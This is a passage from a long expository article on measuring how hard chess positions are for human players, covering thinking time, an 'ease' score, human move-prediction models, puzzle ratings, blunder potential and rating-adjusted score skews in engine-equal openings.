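Thinking time is a record of players' behavior, which an engine's evaluations cannot provide, and it carries information about difficulty that the gap misses. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, extended the earlier analysis to more than 215,000 professional moves. In slow games, each extra minute of thinking was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point lower chance of playing the engine's first choice. In blitz, ten extra seconds were associated with a drop of about 11 percentage points.

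Most of this relationship remained after the researchers allowed for the gap, the time left on the clock and the amount of searching the engine had to do. They interpret the remainder as difficulty that the player felt but the engine-based measures did not capture. Accuracy fell steadily from the fastest tenth of moves to the slowest, so the pattern was not confined to a few obvious moves that everyone plays at once. It also held when they measured how much each move lost, so it does not come only from harmless choices between near-equal moves.

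Difficult positions cause both long thought and mistakes, so the link between the two doesn't mean that thinking makes moves worse. In earlier experiments, players generally chose better moves when they had more time. Thinking time also depends on things other than the position. Players in the 2022 sample spent about 6 seconds more on a move for every extra minute they had left, and players in the 2026 paper slowed down after surprising moves by their opponents.

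Players may also think longer because they expect it to help them find a better move. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested this idea on more than 12 million Lichess games. For each position, they had Stockfish choose one move after a one-ply search and another after a 15-ply search, then used the deeper search to calculate how much the second choice improved the player's chance of winning. In ten-minute games, players spent about 6.7 seconds longer on average when the improvement was 40 percentage points than when it was zero. Stronger players matched their thinking time more closely to the improvement.

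A position can be hard as measured by the benefit of searching but easy as measured by the gap. In one of Russek and colleagues' examples, Black can take a pawn with the queen, the move Stockfish prefers at one ply. But the capture takes the queen away from defending the king and allows White a winning attack that begins with a rook sacrifice. Black should offer a queen exchange instead. If that is the only good defence, the gap is large and the choice adds almost nothing to Barthelemy's score, although a player who acts on first impressions will lose.

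Thinking time doesn't reliably reveal this kind of trap either. A player who sees the danger may think for a long time and then defend correctly, while one who misses it may take the pawn at once, making the position look easy. A long think also doesn't always mean that the first idea was wrong. Russek and colleagues found that people slowed down even when the one-ply choice was already best, if a deeper search substantially changed the evaluations of the candidate moves. The players could not have known in advance that their first choice was right.

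## Scoring a position by how natural its good moves look

The trap that Russek and colleagues describe is dangerous because the losing queen capture looks attractive, and the gap does not measure this. To warn a player about such a position, a measure must include an estimate of how likely people are to play each move, as well as how much the move would worsen the player's position.

### The ease score

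In November 2025, the Lichess user matstc proposed a score that combines the two, in a blog post titled *A Chess Metric*. The score, "ease", is close to 1 for a very easy position and close to 0 for a treacherous one. It uses the engine Lc0, also known as Leela Chess Zero. Before Leela searches a position, its neural network gives every legal move a probability. matstc interprets these probabilities as the intuition of a very strong player, and uses them to estimate how natural each move looks to a person. The formula is

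ease = 1 − [Σ Pᵢ^1.5 × (Qmax − Qᵢ) / 2]^(1/3)

Pᵢ is the network's probability for move i. Qᵢ is the evaluation of that move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and Qmax is the evaluation of the best move. The best move adds nothing to the sum, because its Q equals Qmax. An inferior move adds a lot only if it looks natural and is much worse than the best move. A win and a loss differ by 2 on this scale but by 1 in expected score, so dividing by 2 converts each difference in Q into a loss of expected score.

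matstc's worked example has two candidate moves. One wins (Q = 1) and has a probability of 0.9. The other only draws (Q = 0) and has a probability of 0.1.

- The winning move adds 0.9^1.5 × 0 = 0.
- The drawing move adds 0.1^1.5 × 1/2 = 0.0316 × 0.5 = 0.0158.
- The cube root of 0.0158 is 0.25, so the ease is 0.75.

The post describes P as a percentage from 0 to 100, but the calculation only works with fractions. Entering 10% as 10 instead of 0.1 would give an ease of −1.5.

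In the comments under *A Chess Metric*, matstc calls the two exponents "quite arbitrary" and explains that without them the scores bunched together in the middle. The cube root spreads out the scores of easy positions. The power of 1.5 gives extra weight to moves with a high probability, so a position oddly scores as easier when the same chance of error is spread over several moves. Suppose a player has a 50% chance of turning a win into a draw. The ease is 0.44 if one move accounts for that 50%, but 0.57 if five equally bad moves have a 10% chance each.

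### When a hard puzzle scores as easier

matstc published scores for seven positions:

| Position | Ease |
|---|---|
| Simple rook endgame | 0.92 |
| Starting position | 0.83 |
| Italian Game (a common opening) | 0.81 |
| Queen's Gambit Declined (another) | 0.79 |
| Easy puzzle | 0.74 |
| Hard puzzle | 0.53 |
| Intermediate puzzle | 0.48 |

The order is mostly sensible, but the hard puzzle is rated easier than the intermediate one. matstc suggests that the hard puzzle's first move may be fairly easy to find. A chess puzzle usually requires several correct moves in a row, and the ease score covers only the first.

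This is a serious limitation for advice, because an engine's recommendation already supplies the first move. One commenter under *A Chess Metric* describes two positions that each have a single forced move. Both get an ease of 1, even if one leads to a simple draw and the other to a very complex position.

matstc also wrote a version that looks further ahead, which Noobmasterplayer123, in *Extended Ease Metric (2)*, quotes. It covers the player's next three moves. The opponent always replies with the best move, while the player may choose any move that looks natural enough. The result is the lowest ease of any position along the way. matstc reasons that an opponent will steer towards the hardest path. But three awkward decisions in a row then score the same as one, and a single bad position counts in full even if the player would rarely reach it.

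Noobmasterplayer123 objects that the player in this version may choose natural but bad moves while the opponent plays perfectly, so many of the paths lead to lost positions. The proposed replacement follows the engine's principal variation and subtracts the ease at the start from the ease at the end. This ignores the positions in between, so a line whose ease goes from 0.8 to 0.2 and back to 0.8 would count as no harder than its starting position, even though the player has to get through the difficult positions in the middle.

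As another shortcut to save computing time, Noobmasterplayer123's *Extended Ease Metric (1)* considers only Stockfish's five best moves. This leaves out many natural-looking blunders, which are the most important moves to include but often rank below fifth.

matstc judged the seven scores by personal intuition. Under *A Chess Metric*, a commenter proposed checking whether ease is low just before real players blunder, and matstc agreed that comparing it with changes in evaluation over many positions would be a good way to calibrate it. The ratings of Lichess puzzles are another possible check.

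### Models that predict human moves

Leela's network learned from games that the engine played against itself, so its move probabilities don't reflect which moves an average person would consider first. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested a recent Leela network on 10,000 chess puzzles, and the network solved 93.5% of them by playing its most probable move without any search. A score based on such a network will make many positions look easier than they are for a club player. matstc acknowledged this problem and suggested trying Maia, a family of models that predict human moves.

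The original Maia (2020) used a separate network for each rating band, trained on games from that band. Maia-2 (2024) replaced these with a single network that takes the players' ratings as an input. Allie (2025) works like a language model, reading the moves of a game in order and predicting the next one. It also predicts how long the player will think. Its input includes ratings and the game's time limits, as *UniMaia* (2026) describes.

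Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues introduced in May 2026, reads the current position, the seven before it and both players' ratings. During training, the network learns one list of numbers to represent a rating of 0 and another to represent a rating of 5000. It represents any rating R in between by a weighted average of the two:

e(R) = (1 − R/5000) × e(weak) + (R/5000) × e(strong)

A player rated 1500 is therefore 70% "weak" and 30% "strong". Changing R gives the probabilities for a different player in the same position.

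Researchers usually report how often a model's most probable move is the one that the person played. Monroe and colleagues compared several models on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, leaving out opening moves and positions reached after a player had dropped below 30 seconds:

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
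| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

The most accurate model so far also accounts for the clock. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) added the remaining time and the pace of recent moves to the Maia-3 design. On blitz games from May 2026, filtered in the same way, the new model predicted 57.88% of moves, compared with 57.46% for Maia-3. The lead grew to almost 5 percentage points when players had less than 5% of their starting time left.

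An accuracy of 57% is better than it sounds, because two people with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position, so a model that predicts one move cannot be right every time. For measuring difficulty, accuracy matters less than whether the model's probabilities match how often players choose each move. If 40% of players at some level fall into a trap, the model should give the losing move a probability of about 0.4, whether or not that move is its top prediction.

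### Expected loss for a player of a given rating

With a human move model in place of Leela's network, the arbitrary exponents are no longer necessary. The expected loss for a player rated R is

L(R) = Σ p_R(m) × (V_best − V(m))

Here p_R(m) is the probability that a player rated R chooses move m, V(m) is the expected score after that move under perfect play, and V_best is the expected score after the best move. If both exponents in the ease formula were 1, ease would equal 1 minus this loss.

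In an invented position, the best move is a quiet defence and the natural move is a capture:

| Move | Expected score afterwards | Chosen by players rated 1200 | Chosen by players rated 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet defence | 0.70 | 20% | 70% |
| Capture | 0.50 | 60% | 28% |
| Blunder | 0.20 | 20% | 2% |

For the weaker player, rated 1200, the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.22. For the stronger player, it is 0.28 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.50, or about 0.07. The weaker player's expected loss is about three times as large, although the engine's evaluations are the same for both.

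The measure also gives the right answer for the club player choosing between moves A and B. The expected loss is 0.25 after move A and 0.02 after move B. Subtracting each loss from that move's value under perfect play gives its value under human play.

That subtraction works because everything in the example depends on one follow-up. In a real game, every later move can also lose value. The value under human play is the value under perfect play, minus the player's expected losses over the rest of the game, plus the opponent's. The expected loss in one position is only the first term of this sum, so it ignores later moves, as the one-move ease score does. Systems that use human models to recommend moves have to estimate the whole sum.

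### How far to trust the probabilities

Expected loss depends heavily on rare, serious mistakes, which are the hardest to predict. *Otter* (2026), which presents another model that uses the clock, reports that the model systematically underpredicts blunders and describes this as a limitation of all earlier human chess models. Blunders are infrequent, so they have little influence on training. Underpredicting them would make positions look safer than they are.

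The problem is smaller when a calculation uses all the probabilities instead of only the most likely move. Dziwniel and Lu estimated their models' average expected loss by sampling moves from the predicted probabilities and measuring the loss with Stockfish. People lost about 60 centipawns per move when they had plenty of time and 136 when they had almost none. The model that used the clock stayed within a few centipawns of the human average at every level of time pressure. An otherwise similar model without the clock lost about 15 centipawns less than people did when time was nearly gone.

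The difficulty of a position therefore depends on the player's remaining time as well as their rating. Players who were short of time blundered on 11.6% of moves, and the clock-aware model blundered on 11.4% in the same positions. When Dziwniel and Lu told the model that the players had plenty of time, its blunder rate in those positions fell to 9.0%. A warning based on rating alone would be too mild for someone with ten seconds left. However, these rates are averages over many thousands of positions, and a model can match an average while being badly wrong about a particular trap.

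For the strongest players, the error probably goes the other way, and Maia-3's expected losses are too high. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combined Maia-3's probabilities with Stockfish's evaluations of the moves. For players rated above 3000 on Lichess, this and a small adjustment for each player's style raised accuracy from 61.1% to 68.4%. The evaluations helped most where Maia-3's most probable move had a tactical flaw and the player avoided it. Maia-3 does no search, so it overestimates how often elite players make mistakes that they would avoid by calculating.

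Training data are also a problem at this level. Carlson found that between 76% and 98% of the unfiltered data for ratings above 3000 came from engine accounts or accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules. These accounts, which Carlson removed, supplied hardly any of the data below 2500.

A model can predict the chance of a serious mistake directly instead of calculating an average loss. The original Maia paper, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), defines a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, and trains a network to predict whether the next move will be one. It suggests that players could use such predictions to learn which positions might be difficult for them. A blunder probability is easier to explain to a player than an average loss, but it counts a 10-point drop in the chance of winning the same as a 60-point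 drop.

### Regan's projected loss

Kenneth Regan defines difficulty in almost the same way but obtains the probabilities differently. The University at Buffalo's graduate seminar notes, *CSE702 Week 5A*, define difficulty as the loss that the model projects for a human player who has to move in the position. *Time and Difficulty* (Regan, 2024) calls this quantity the hazard.

Regan's model never looks at the board. Its only inputs are the player's rating and the engine's evaluations of the legal moves at various search depths. As the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 5B (Thu 2/29)* explains, the basic version gives a move that is δ centipawns worse than the best one the probability

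p = p₁^exp((δ/s)^c)

Here p₁ is the probability of the best move, s is the player's sensitivity to small differences, and c is the player's consistency. p₁ takes the value that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. If there are only two moves and δ equals s, the best move has a probability of about 67% and the other about 33%.

In this version, the best move is always the most likely one, so the model can't represent a trap that most players fall into. Regan later added evaluations from shallower searches, reasoning that weaker players are "more likely to be diverted by shiny objects". A move that looks good in a shallow search but fails in a deeper one now gets a higher probability. The revised model ranks an inferior move as the most likely choice in 10% to 20% of positions.

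An analysis mentioned in the University at Buffalo notes provides evidence that the losses are real. From positions with the same evaluation, people scored 0.02 to 0.03 points less when it was their turn to move than when it was their opponent's, but computers did not. Having to move gives a person the first chance to make a mistake.

Regan tested the difficulty measure himself, and the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Seminar Week 8* calls the outcome "a resounding mess". He compared positions where the projected loss was at least twice the average with positions where it was at most half the average. Players should have lost at least four times as much in the first group, but they lost less than twice as much. They also found the engine's first choice more often in the supposedly difficult positions.

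The same pattern appears in games from a 2024 team championship for older players. Regan used the quality of players' moves to estimate how well those rated between 2000 and 2200 performed. Their estimated performance was about 2125 overall. It rose to about 2255 in positions with a hazard at least 1.5 times normal and fell to about 1800, with a margin of error of 180 points, where the hazard was at most half of normal. The model therefore predicted too many losses in dangerous positions and too few in safe ones.

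Regan traces this to the kind of position that gets the highest projected loss. If several moves are nearly as good as the best one, a mistake loses little. If every other move is a terrible blunder, the model gives those moves almost no probability. The projected loss is highest in between, where one move is clearly better than the rest, and people often find that move. The problem may be the model's probabilities rather than the definition of difficulty. Repeating the test with a human move model would help settle this, because its probabilities come from the moves people played rather than from the engine's evaluations.

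### Two positions that the measures rank differently

Suppose that in position 1 the best move is 200 centipawns better than the second best, but looks so unnatural that only 10% of club players find it. The others all play the second-best move. In position 2, the gap is 5 centipawns and half the players find the best move. Barthelemy's scale for intermediate players is 50, so the variation entropy of each choice is

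- position 1: log₂(1 + exp(−200/50)) = 0.03 bits
- position 2: log₂(1 + exp(−5/50)) = 0.93 bits

The expected losses, here in centipawns, are

- position 1: 0.9 × 200 = 180
- position 2: 0.5 × 5 = 2.5

Position 2 is about 35 times as hard as position 1 by variation entropy, but position 1 is 72 times as hard as position 2 by expected loss. Position 1 is also harder by the ease score, which is 0.47 for position 1 and 0.88 for position 2. Both ease scores were calculated using the players' actual choices as P, Lichess's curve for converting centipawns, and a best move worth 0.00.

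Most of this disagreement comes from the probabilities. Barthelemy's formula implies that 98% of intermediate players find the move in position 1. If that were true, the expected loss would be only 3.6 centipawns, hardly more than in position 2. To detect the trap, the calculation therefore needs an accurate estimate of how often people fall for it, as well as how much they lose when they do.

The measures define "difficult" differently. Variation entropy measures how hard it is to tell the engine's choice from a close alternative. The probability that a human move model assigns to the best move measures how hard that move is to find without help. Expected loss combines that difficulty with how much worse the position gets if the player misses the move, so it is the most useful of the three for deciding whether a player needs a warning. Like value under human play, it does not distinguish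 frequent small mistakes from rare large ones. Ease measures the same thing as expected loss, but for a player with Leela's intuition. None of these measures shows whether the player understands the reason for a move.

In a real game, a low expected loss can also be misleading. When Hans Niemann played Sam Shankland at the 2023 US Championship, he reached a position in which 14 moves had exactly the same evaluation, slightly in Shankland's favour, according to University at Buffalo data. Regan's model gave the position a difficulty below 0.02, where 1.00 is average, because Niemann could choose any of the 14 moves without worsening his evaluation. Regan considers the position far from trivial, since Niemann needed to prepare a defence before the crisis came, and he lost 15 moves later. The variation entropy of the choice among the 14 moves would be a full bit, but it would also be a full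 bit in a dead draw.

Regan describes a similar danger in the endgame of rook against rook and bishop. Nearly every move by the defender may keep the evaluation at 0.00, but some lead to positions where only one move still draws. The expected loss is close to zero until the defender reaches such a position.

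## Difficulty measured from human attempts at puzzles and endgames

Expected loss depends on an estimate of how often people will make mistakes. For positions that thousands of people have already faced, researchers can count the mistakes instead. Chess websites rate puzzles by how well solvers do on them. Endgames with very few pieces recur in online games, and computers can identify exactly which moves in them were mistakes.

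### How a puzzle earns a rating

Lichess treats each attempt at a puzzle as a game between the solver and the puzzle, which the puzzle wins if the solver fails (*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, 2026). Both have ratings, which change after each attempt. If strong solvers keep failing a puzzle, its rating rises until its results match what the rating predicts.

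Lichess calculates these ratings with Glicko-2, a relative of the Elo system that also tracks each rating's uncertainty, called the rating deviation. A new puzzle has a large deviation, so its rating changes a lot after each attempt. Both the deviation and the changes shrink with more attempts. The true rating should lie within two deviations of the displayed one about 95% of the time. *Predicting Chess Puzzle Difficulty with Transformers* (Miłosz and Kapusta, 2024) examined 4.2 million Lichess puzzles. Most had deviations between 80 and 90 points, but those of rarely attempted puzzles often exceeded 200.

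The Elo formula gives a good idea of what a puzzle rating means for a particular solver:

chance of solving = 1 / (1 + 10^((puzzle rating − solver rating) / 400))

For a solver rated 1500, this gives:

| Puzzle rating | Chance of solving |
|---|---|
| 1100 | 91% |
| 1300 | 76% |
| 1500 | 50% |
| 1700 | 24% |
| 1900 | 9% |

If the puzzle rated 1700 has a deviation of 85, its true rating could be anywhere from 1530 to 1870, and the solver's chance of solving it could be anywhere from 46% to 11%. Glicko-2's own formula allows for this uncertainty, but its results are similar when deviations are small.

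In the invented case of moves A and B, the club player found the follow-up to A half the time and the follow-up to B four times in five. If these follow-ups were puzzles, the first would have the same rating as the player and the second would be rated about 240 points lower. Those ratings would not be enough to decide which move to recommend, because they don't measure how bad it is to miss the follow-up.

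The solver's rating in the formula is their puzzle rating, not their game rating. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nie, Badrinath and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Chess.com, which keeps puzzle and game ratings separate and eventually fixes each puzzle's rating. The paper's data cover 1.54 billion attempts at 441,113 puzzles in one year, or about 3,500 attempts per puzzle. Chess.com picks puzzles within 200 points of the solver's rating and switches to easier ones after failures, so few people attempt puzzles far above their level. A figure such as the 9% in the table therefore relies more on the formula than on observed attempts.

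### Predicting a rating without attempts

Nobody has attempted a new position, so its rating has to be predicted. In the IEEE BigData Cup, a 2024 competition, entrants predicted puzzle ratings from the starting position and the solution. Lichess lists Tyler Woodruff, Oleg Filatov and Marco Cognetta as the winning team.

Miłosz and Kapusta came 11th with GlickFormer, a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. It analyses each position in which the solver has to move, then combines the results in order, much as a video model combines frames. On 42,000 Lichess puzzles kept out of its training, its predictions were off by 218 points on average, compared with 227 for a simpler network that took in all the positions at once. Only 27% of GlickFormer's predictions fell within one rating deviation of the puzzle's rating. About 68% would have if uncertainty in the ratings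 had been the only source of error.

In the competition, an early version of GlickFormer had a mean squared error of 158,292, which corresponds to a typical error of about 398 points. Some of this error came from the test data. According to Zyśko, Ślęzak and colleagues (2025), in *FedCSIS 2025 knowledgepit.ai Competition*, many of the test puzzles had received too few attempts to move far from their starting rating of 1500. A model that correctly rated one of these puzzles as very hard would have had a larger error as a result.

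For a second competition in 2025, the organisers recruited more solvers, showed them the least-attempted puzzles first and dropped any puzzle with fewer than ten attempts, which left 2,283 puzzles. The winner's mean squared error was about 52,300, a typical error of 229 points. The winning entry was built on Maia-2, a human move model, and most of the other leading teams also used networks from the Maia family or Leela. This is some evidence that models trained to predict human moves learn something about measured difficulty, although the entries combined so many components that the contribution of each is unclear.

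An error of 229 points is large for someone deciding whether to follow advice. If a solver is predicted to have an even chance of solving a puzzle, the true chance is 21% if the puzzle is 229 points harder than predicted, and 79% if it is 229 points easier. The predictions were worst for puzzles rated below 1000 or above 2400. Teams could mark the 10% of puzzles where they trusted their predictions least, and the organisers replaced those predictions with the true ratings. But teams often could not tell which predictions were wrong. Even the best team's selection left a mean squared error 43% higher than if it had identified its worst errors perfectly.

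The most recent results come from S I, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of difficulty matches the real one exactly and 0 when the two are unrelated. Their own systems combine a language model with Leela:

| System | Rank correlation with puzzle ratings |
|---|---|
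| GPT-5 alone | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 with Leela's analysis as text | 0.48 |
| Trained language model with Leela's analysis as text | 0.45 |
| Same model, also given Leela's internal activations | 0.71 |

The paper's more detailed results put the last figure at 0.67, still far above the others. The two trained systems used the same language model, engine and training method. The text included Leela's preferred moves and their evaluations, so these must lack much of what makes a puzzle hard for people. This is consistent with the weakness of measures based only on the gap. But a small network given Leela's activations but no language model reached only 0.15, so the activations alone are not enough.

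It is hard to say whether this system is better than the 2025 winner. Rank correlation does not measure the size of errors, so a model that rated every puzzle 300 points too high would still score a perfect 1. S I and colleagues list GlickFormer as the specialist model for the task but give no score for it.

### Search trees and expert judgement

Neural networks predict difficulty without an explanation. In *Predicting Problem Difficulty in Chess*, Bratko, Hristova and Guid (2021) tried to derive difficulty from the work a solver has to do. Their program builds a "meaningful search tree", which approximates the lines an expert would consider, and learns to estimate difficulty from the tree's properties.

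Suppose a solution takes three moves and the opponent replies twice. The solver has one line to calculate if each reply is forced, but nine if the opponent has three serious replies each time. A count of legal moves would obscure this difference, because most legal moves are too poor for a person to spend time on.

The program's estimates agreed well with difficulties measured on Chess Tempo, a training website, and with the average difficulty that players in the experiment reported. An earlier program from the same research group separated easy from difficult problems with high accuracy. A tree can still overstate the difficulty when the solver recognises a pattern, since someone who knows a standard checkmate may not need to calculate any of the nine lines.

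Hristova, Guid and Bratko found in 2014 that even experts have trouble judging the difficulty of tactical problems, as Miłosz and Kapusta note. Asking a strong player how hard a position is may therefore be unreliable, even if it seems simpler. The 2014 finding is compatible with the later result on average reported difficulty, because individual judges' errors can cancel out in an average.

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) reports a related test of visitors to two chess forums. Each question showed two simple endgames from real games, with the players' ratings and remaining time, and asked in which one White had made a serious mistake. The 720 participants gave about 6,000 answers and were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program was right 79% of the time, and nearly all of its accuracy came from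 a single number.

### Counting the ways to go wrong

That number depends on knowing for certain which moves are mistakes. For positions with up to six pieces, kings included, computers have worked backwards from every possible ending and stored the result of perfect play in a table called a tablebase. Anderson and colleagues define a blunder as a move that worsens this result, for instance by turning a win into a draw. They define the blunder potential of a position as

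β = b / n

where n is the number of legal moves and b is the number that are blunders. If 15 of 20 legal moves throw away a win, β is 0.75, and a player who moved at random would blunder 75% of the time.

People do much better than that. Anderson and colleagues examined 24.6 million positions from amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and 880,000 from international tournaments. They left out positions that were already lost, where no move can make the result worse. The blunder rates roughly followed a simple model in which each sound move is c times as likely as each blunder:

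blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1) × β)

The best fit for c was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. The formula then gives these rates:

| Blunder potential | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2% | 0.3% |
| 0.50 | 6% | 1% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 38% | 8% |

Unlike variation entropy, blunder potential (β) gives a sensible score in a dead draw, where it is 0 because no move can lose. But β counts absurd moves and tempting ones equally. If only one recapture holds the position and every other move loses, β is close to 1, however obvious the recapture is. On average, blunder rates rose with β even when there was only one sound move, so such obvious cases do not dominate the data. But β could still be useless as a warning in a particular position where the only sound move is obvious.

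The opponent's possible replies provide some of the missing information. A blunder is harder to recognise if the opponent would struggle to punish it. In positions with only one sound move, players blundered more often when more of the opponent's possible replies to the blunders were mistakes. In positions with only one blunder, the relationship was reversed, and Anderson and colleagues could not explain why.

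### Skill, time and the position

Anderson and colleagues used the same endgames to compare the position's difficulty with the player's skill and remaining time. Among amateurs rated between 1200 and 1800, raising β by 0.2 increased the blunder rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did. Players rated 2700 blundered more often at a β of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

In games with three minutes per player, the blunder rate changed little until a player had about 10 seconds left. Amateurs rated in the 1500s blundered less often in positions with 8 to 12 seconds left than in positions with a β 0.2 higher and over a minute left.

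Anderson and colleagues then trained a program to predict whether a player would blunder, using a sample in which exactly half of the moves were blunders:

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Time remaining | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All measures of the position | 75% |
| Position, ratings and time | 75% |

Ratings seem to matter little here, even though a player rated 1800 almost always beats one rated 1200, because a small advantage on each move adds up over a whole game. The comparison also depends on how much each factor varies in the sample. Blunder potential runs from almost 0 to almost 1 in these endgames, and ratings would explain more in a set of positions of similar difficulty. Anderson and colleagues tested the extreme case by holding the position fixed, using 25 positions that had each produced more than 500 blunders.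 Predictions from the player's rating alone were 62% correct, those from the time information 54%, and those from both 63%.

The position is also the easiest of the three for an adviser to change. An engine cannot make a club player stronger during a game, but it can recommend a move that leads to positions with fewer ways to go wrong. It would have to look beyond the next position, however, because β, like expected loss, can be low just before a critical position.

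In a few of the most common endgames, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In the examples, the player had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so giving up the win gained nothing and the blunders were not deliberate risks. Describing the difficulty of such a position would require a separate failure rate for each level of player. A puzzle rating cannot do this because its formula assumes that a higher-rated solver always has a better chance, and neither can blunder potential, which has the same value for everyone.

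### Puzzles and real decisions

A puzzle solver knows there is a good move to find, but a player in a game is not told this and may make a routine move without looking for a better one. A puzzle rating therefore probably understates how hard the same move is to find in a game. Puzzle attempts cannot show by how much, because every solver knew that a good move existed.

For a player following an engine's recommendation, the full puzzle's rating can overstate the difficulty, because it includes the first move, which the engine supplies. After the opponent's reply, the rating can understate the difficulty, because the puzzle solver still knows there is a right answer, while the club player who chose move A may not know whether the new position requires one exact move or allows ten. A better test would start the puzzle after the recommended move and the reply, and mix in positions where no special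 move is needed.

The puzzles on these websites are also not typical chess positions. They are extracted automatically from real games, and Miłosz and Kapusta note that the move just before a puzzle begins is often a mistake by the opponent. Many puzzles therefore give people a chance to punish an error, but they may be of little use for measuring how hard it is to follow a recommended quiet move whose benefits appear 20 moves later.

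Miłosz and Kapusta estimate that a reliable rating requires hundreds of attempts by players of different strengths, though ten may be enough for some purposes. In the 2025 competition, predictions were no less accurate for puzzles with 10 to 15 attempts than for those with 30 or more, and a puzzle's rating deviation was a better guide to its reliability than the number of attempts. But most recommendations concern a position that has just arisen in someone's game, which usually no one has attempted before.

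Blunder potential can be calculated without human attempts, but the tablebase covers only positions with six or fewer pieces, and most decisions in a game come long before that. An engine could replace the tablebase if every move that lost more than a chosen amount of its evaluation were counted as a blunder. Anderson and colleagues decided against this because an engine may rate two moves differently even when both lead to the same result, so the count would include harmless moves.

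## Human results from positions the engine calls equal

Blunder potential and puzzle ratings measure how hard it is to find one move or a short sequence. The difficulties of an opening position may appear only many moves later, but they should still affect results. If an engine rates a position as equal but one side is harder to play, that side should score worse in human games. In July 2026, Park tested this on millions of Lichess games and found that positions the engine rates as equal tend to favour one side, usually by a small amount.

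### Selecting 1,661 equal positions

Park took every second game from the Lichess database for October 2025 and kept those in which both players were rated at least 1000. After further filtering, 26.4 million games remained. In the first half of the month, 253,691 positions from the first 40 plies occurred at least 50 times. Park ran a quick 12-ply Stockfish search on these and kept the 140,202 that were within 50 centipawns of equality. Of those, 7,465 had occurred at least 1,000 times.

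Park then searched these common positions to 28 plies. A position qualified if its final evaluation was within 10 centipawns of zero and the evaluations at the last three search depths agreed to within 50 centipawns. This left 1,661 positions. On Lichess's conversion curve, 10 centipawns are worth less than one percentage point of expected score, so these evaluations give almost no advantage to either side.

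Players reached these positions 16.1 million times in about 9 million games, since one game can pass through several of them. Each position occurred about 9,700 times on average.

### Correcting for ratings

White may score well from a position simply because the stronger player usually has White there. Park therefore fitted a curve that predicts White's score from the difference between the two ratings, their average, and the type of game (blitz, rapid or classical). The skew of a position is the average difference between what White scored and what the curve predicted:

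skew = average of (actual score − predicted score)

A positive skew favours White. In blitz, the curve predicts that White will score 0.515 against an equally rated opponent, and each 100 points of rating advantage adds about 0.1. If the White players in a position are 50 points stronger than their opponents on average, the curve predicts about 0.565. If White actually scores 0.60, the skew is +0.035.

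Park fitted the curve to games from the equal positions themselves, so the prediction already includes White's usual benefit from moving first. A skew of zero therefore means that White scores as well as it does in the average equal position, not that each side scores exactly 50%.

### Two groups with no accounts in common

Some of the 1,661 positions will show a large skew by luck. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (Flick, Jensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. Weakened versions of Stockfish played 290 games with each of ten first moves at each of three strength settings. Advancing the queen's pawn one square scored about seven percentage points below the other moves, but only two or three points below them in new games.

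Park guarded against this by measuring every skew twice. Park randomly divided the 1.14 million accounts into groups A and B and kept only the games between players in the same group, so no account contributed to both measurements. About half of the occurrences remained, roughly 4 million in each group.

Some openings favour one colour overall, perhaps only because of the kind of player who chooses them. To remove this effect, Park grouped the positions into families by their codes in a standard opening catalogue, then subtracted each family's average skew. The replication slope describes how well the remaining differences in group A predict those in group B. It would be 0 if the differences were pure luck and 1 if they carried over in full.

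The slope was 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.74. If a position favoured White by 5 points more than its family's average in group A, it favoured White by about 3.5 points more in group B. Park also shuffled the group B skews within each family 1,000 times, and no shuffle produced a slope that high.

Sampling noise pulls the slope towards zero even when the underlying skews are identical in both groups. Park estimates that about 66% of the variation in the group A skews is real and the rest is noise. Dividing the slope of 0.691 by the real share, 0.655, corrects for this noise and gives 1.05, which is consistent with skews that carry over in full. The slope also rises to 0.94 among the 150 most common positions, where the measurements are most precise.

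The October skews predicted the June 2026 skews with a slope of 0.90. This is higher than 0.69 mainly because each measurement used a whole month of games instead of half a month. When Park looked only at June games between players who had not appeared in the October data, the slope was 1.01.

A few of the checks lowered the slope. Some accounts consistently score better than their ratings predict, and they might play one side of certain positions more often. Subtracting each account's average over- or underperformance reduced the slope from 0.68 to 0.53. Some of that drop comes from the method, so lasting differences between accounts can explain less than a fifth of the original slope. The skews replicated separately in blitz and rapid games, but there were too few classical games to tell.

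Even within 10 centipawns of zero, White scored slightly better when the engine's evaluation was slightly higher, but these small differences in evaluation accounted for only about 2% of the variation in skews within families.

### What five points are worth

Half of the positions have a skew of less than about 1.8 percentage points in either direction. Of the 1,661 positions, 566 favoured White in both groups and 671 favoured Black in both. The remaining quarter changed direction between the groups, compared with the roughly half of all positions that would have done so by chance.

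Only 71 positions had a skew of at least 5 points in the same direction in both groups, and only 4 had one of at least 10. The 71 positions belong to 46 lines, and consecutive positions in a line come from nearly the same games, so they are not all separate findings. Some positions are also on the list because their opening as a whole favours one side. When Park shuffled the skews within families, an average of about 24 positions still met the 5-point standard.

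On Park's curve, 100 rating points are worth about 10 percentage points of score, so a skew of 5 percentage points equals a rating advantage of about 50 points. The standard Elo formula gives about 35, but Park's curve comes from these games and fits them better.

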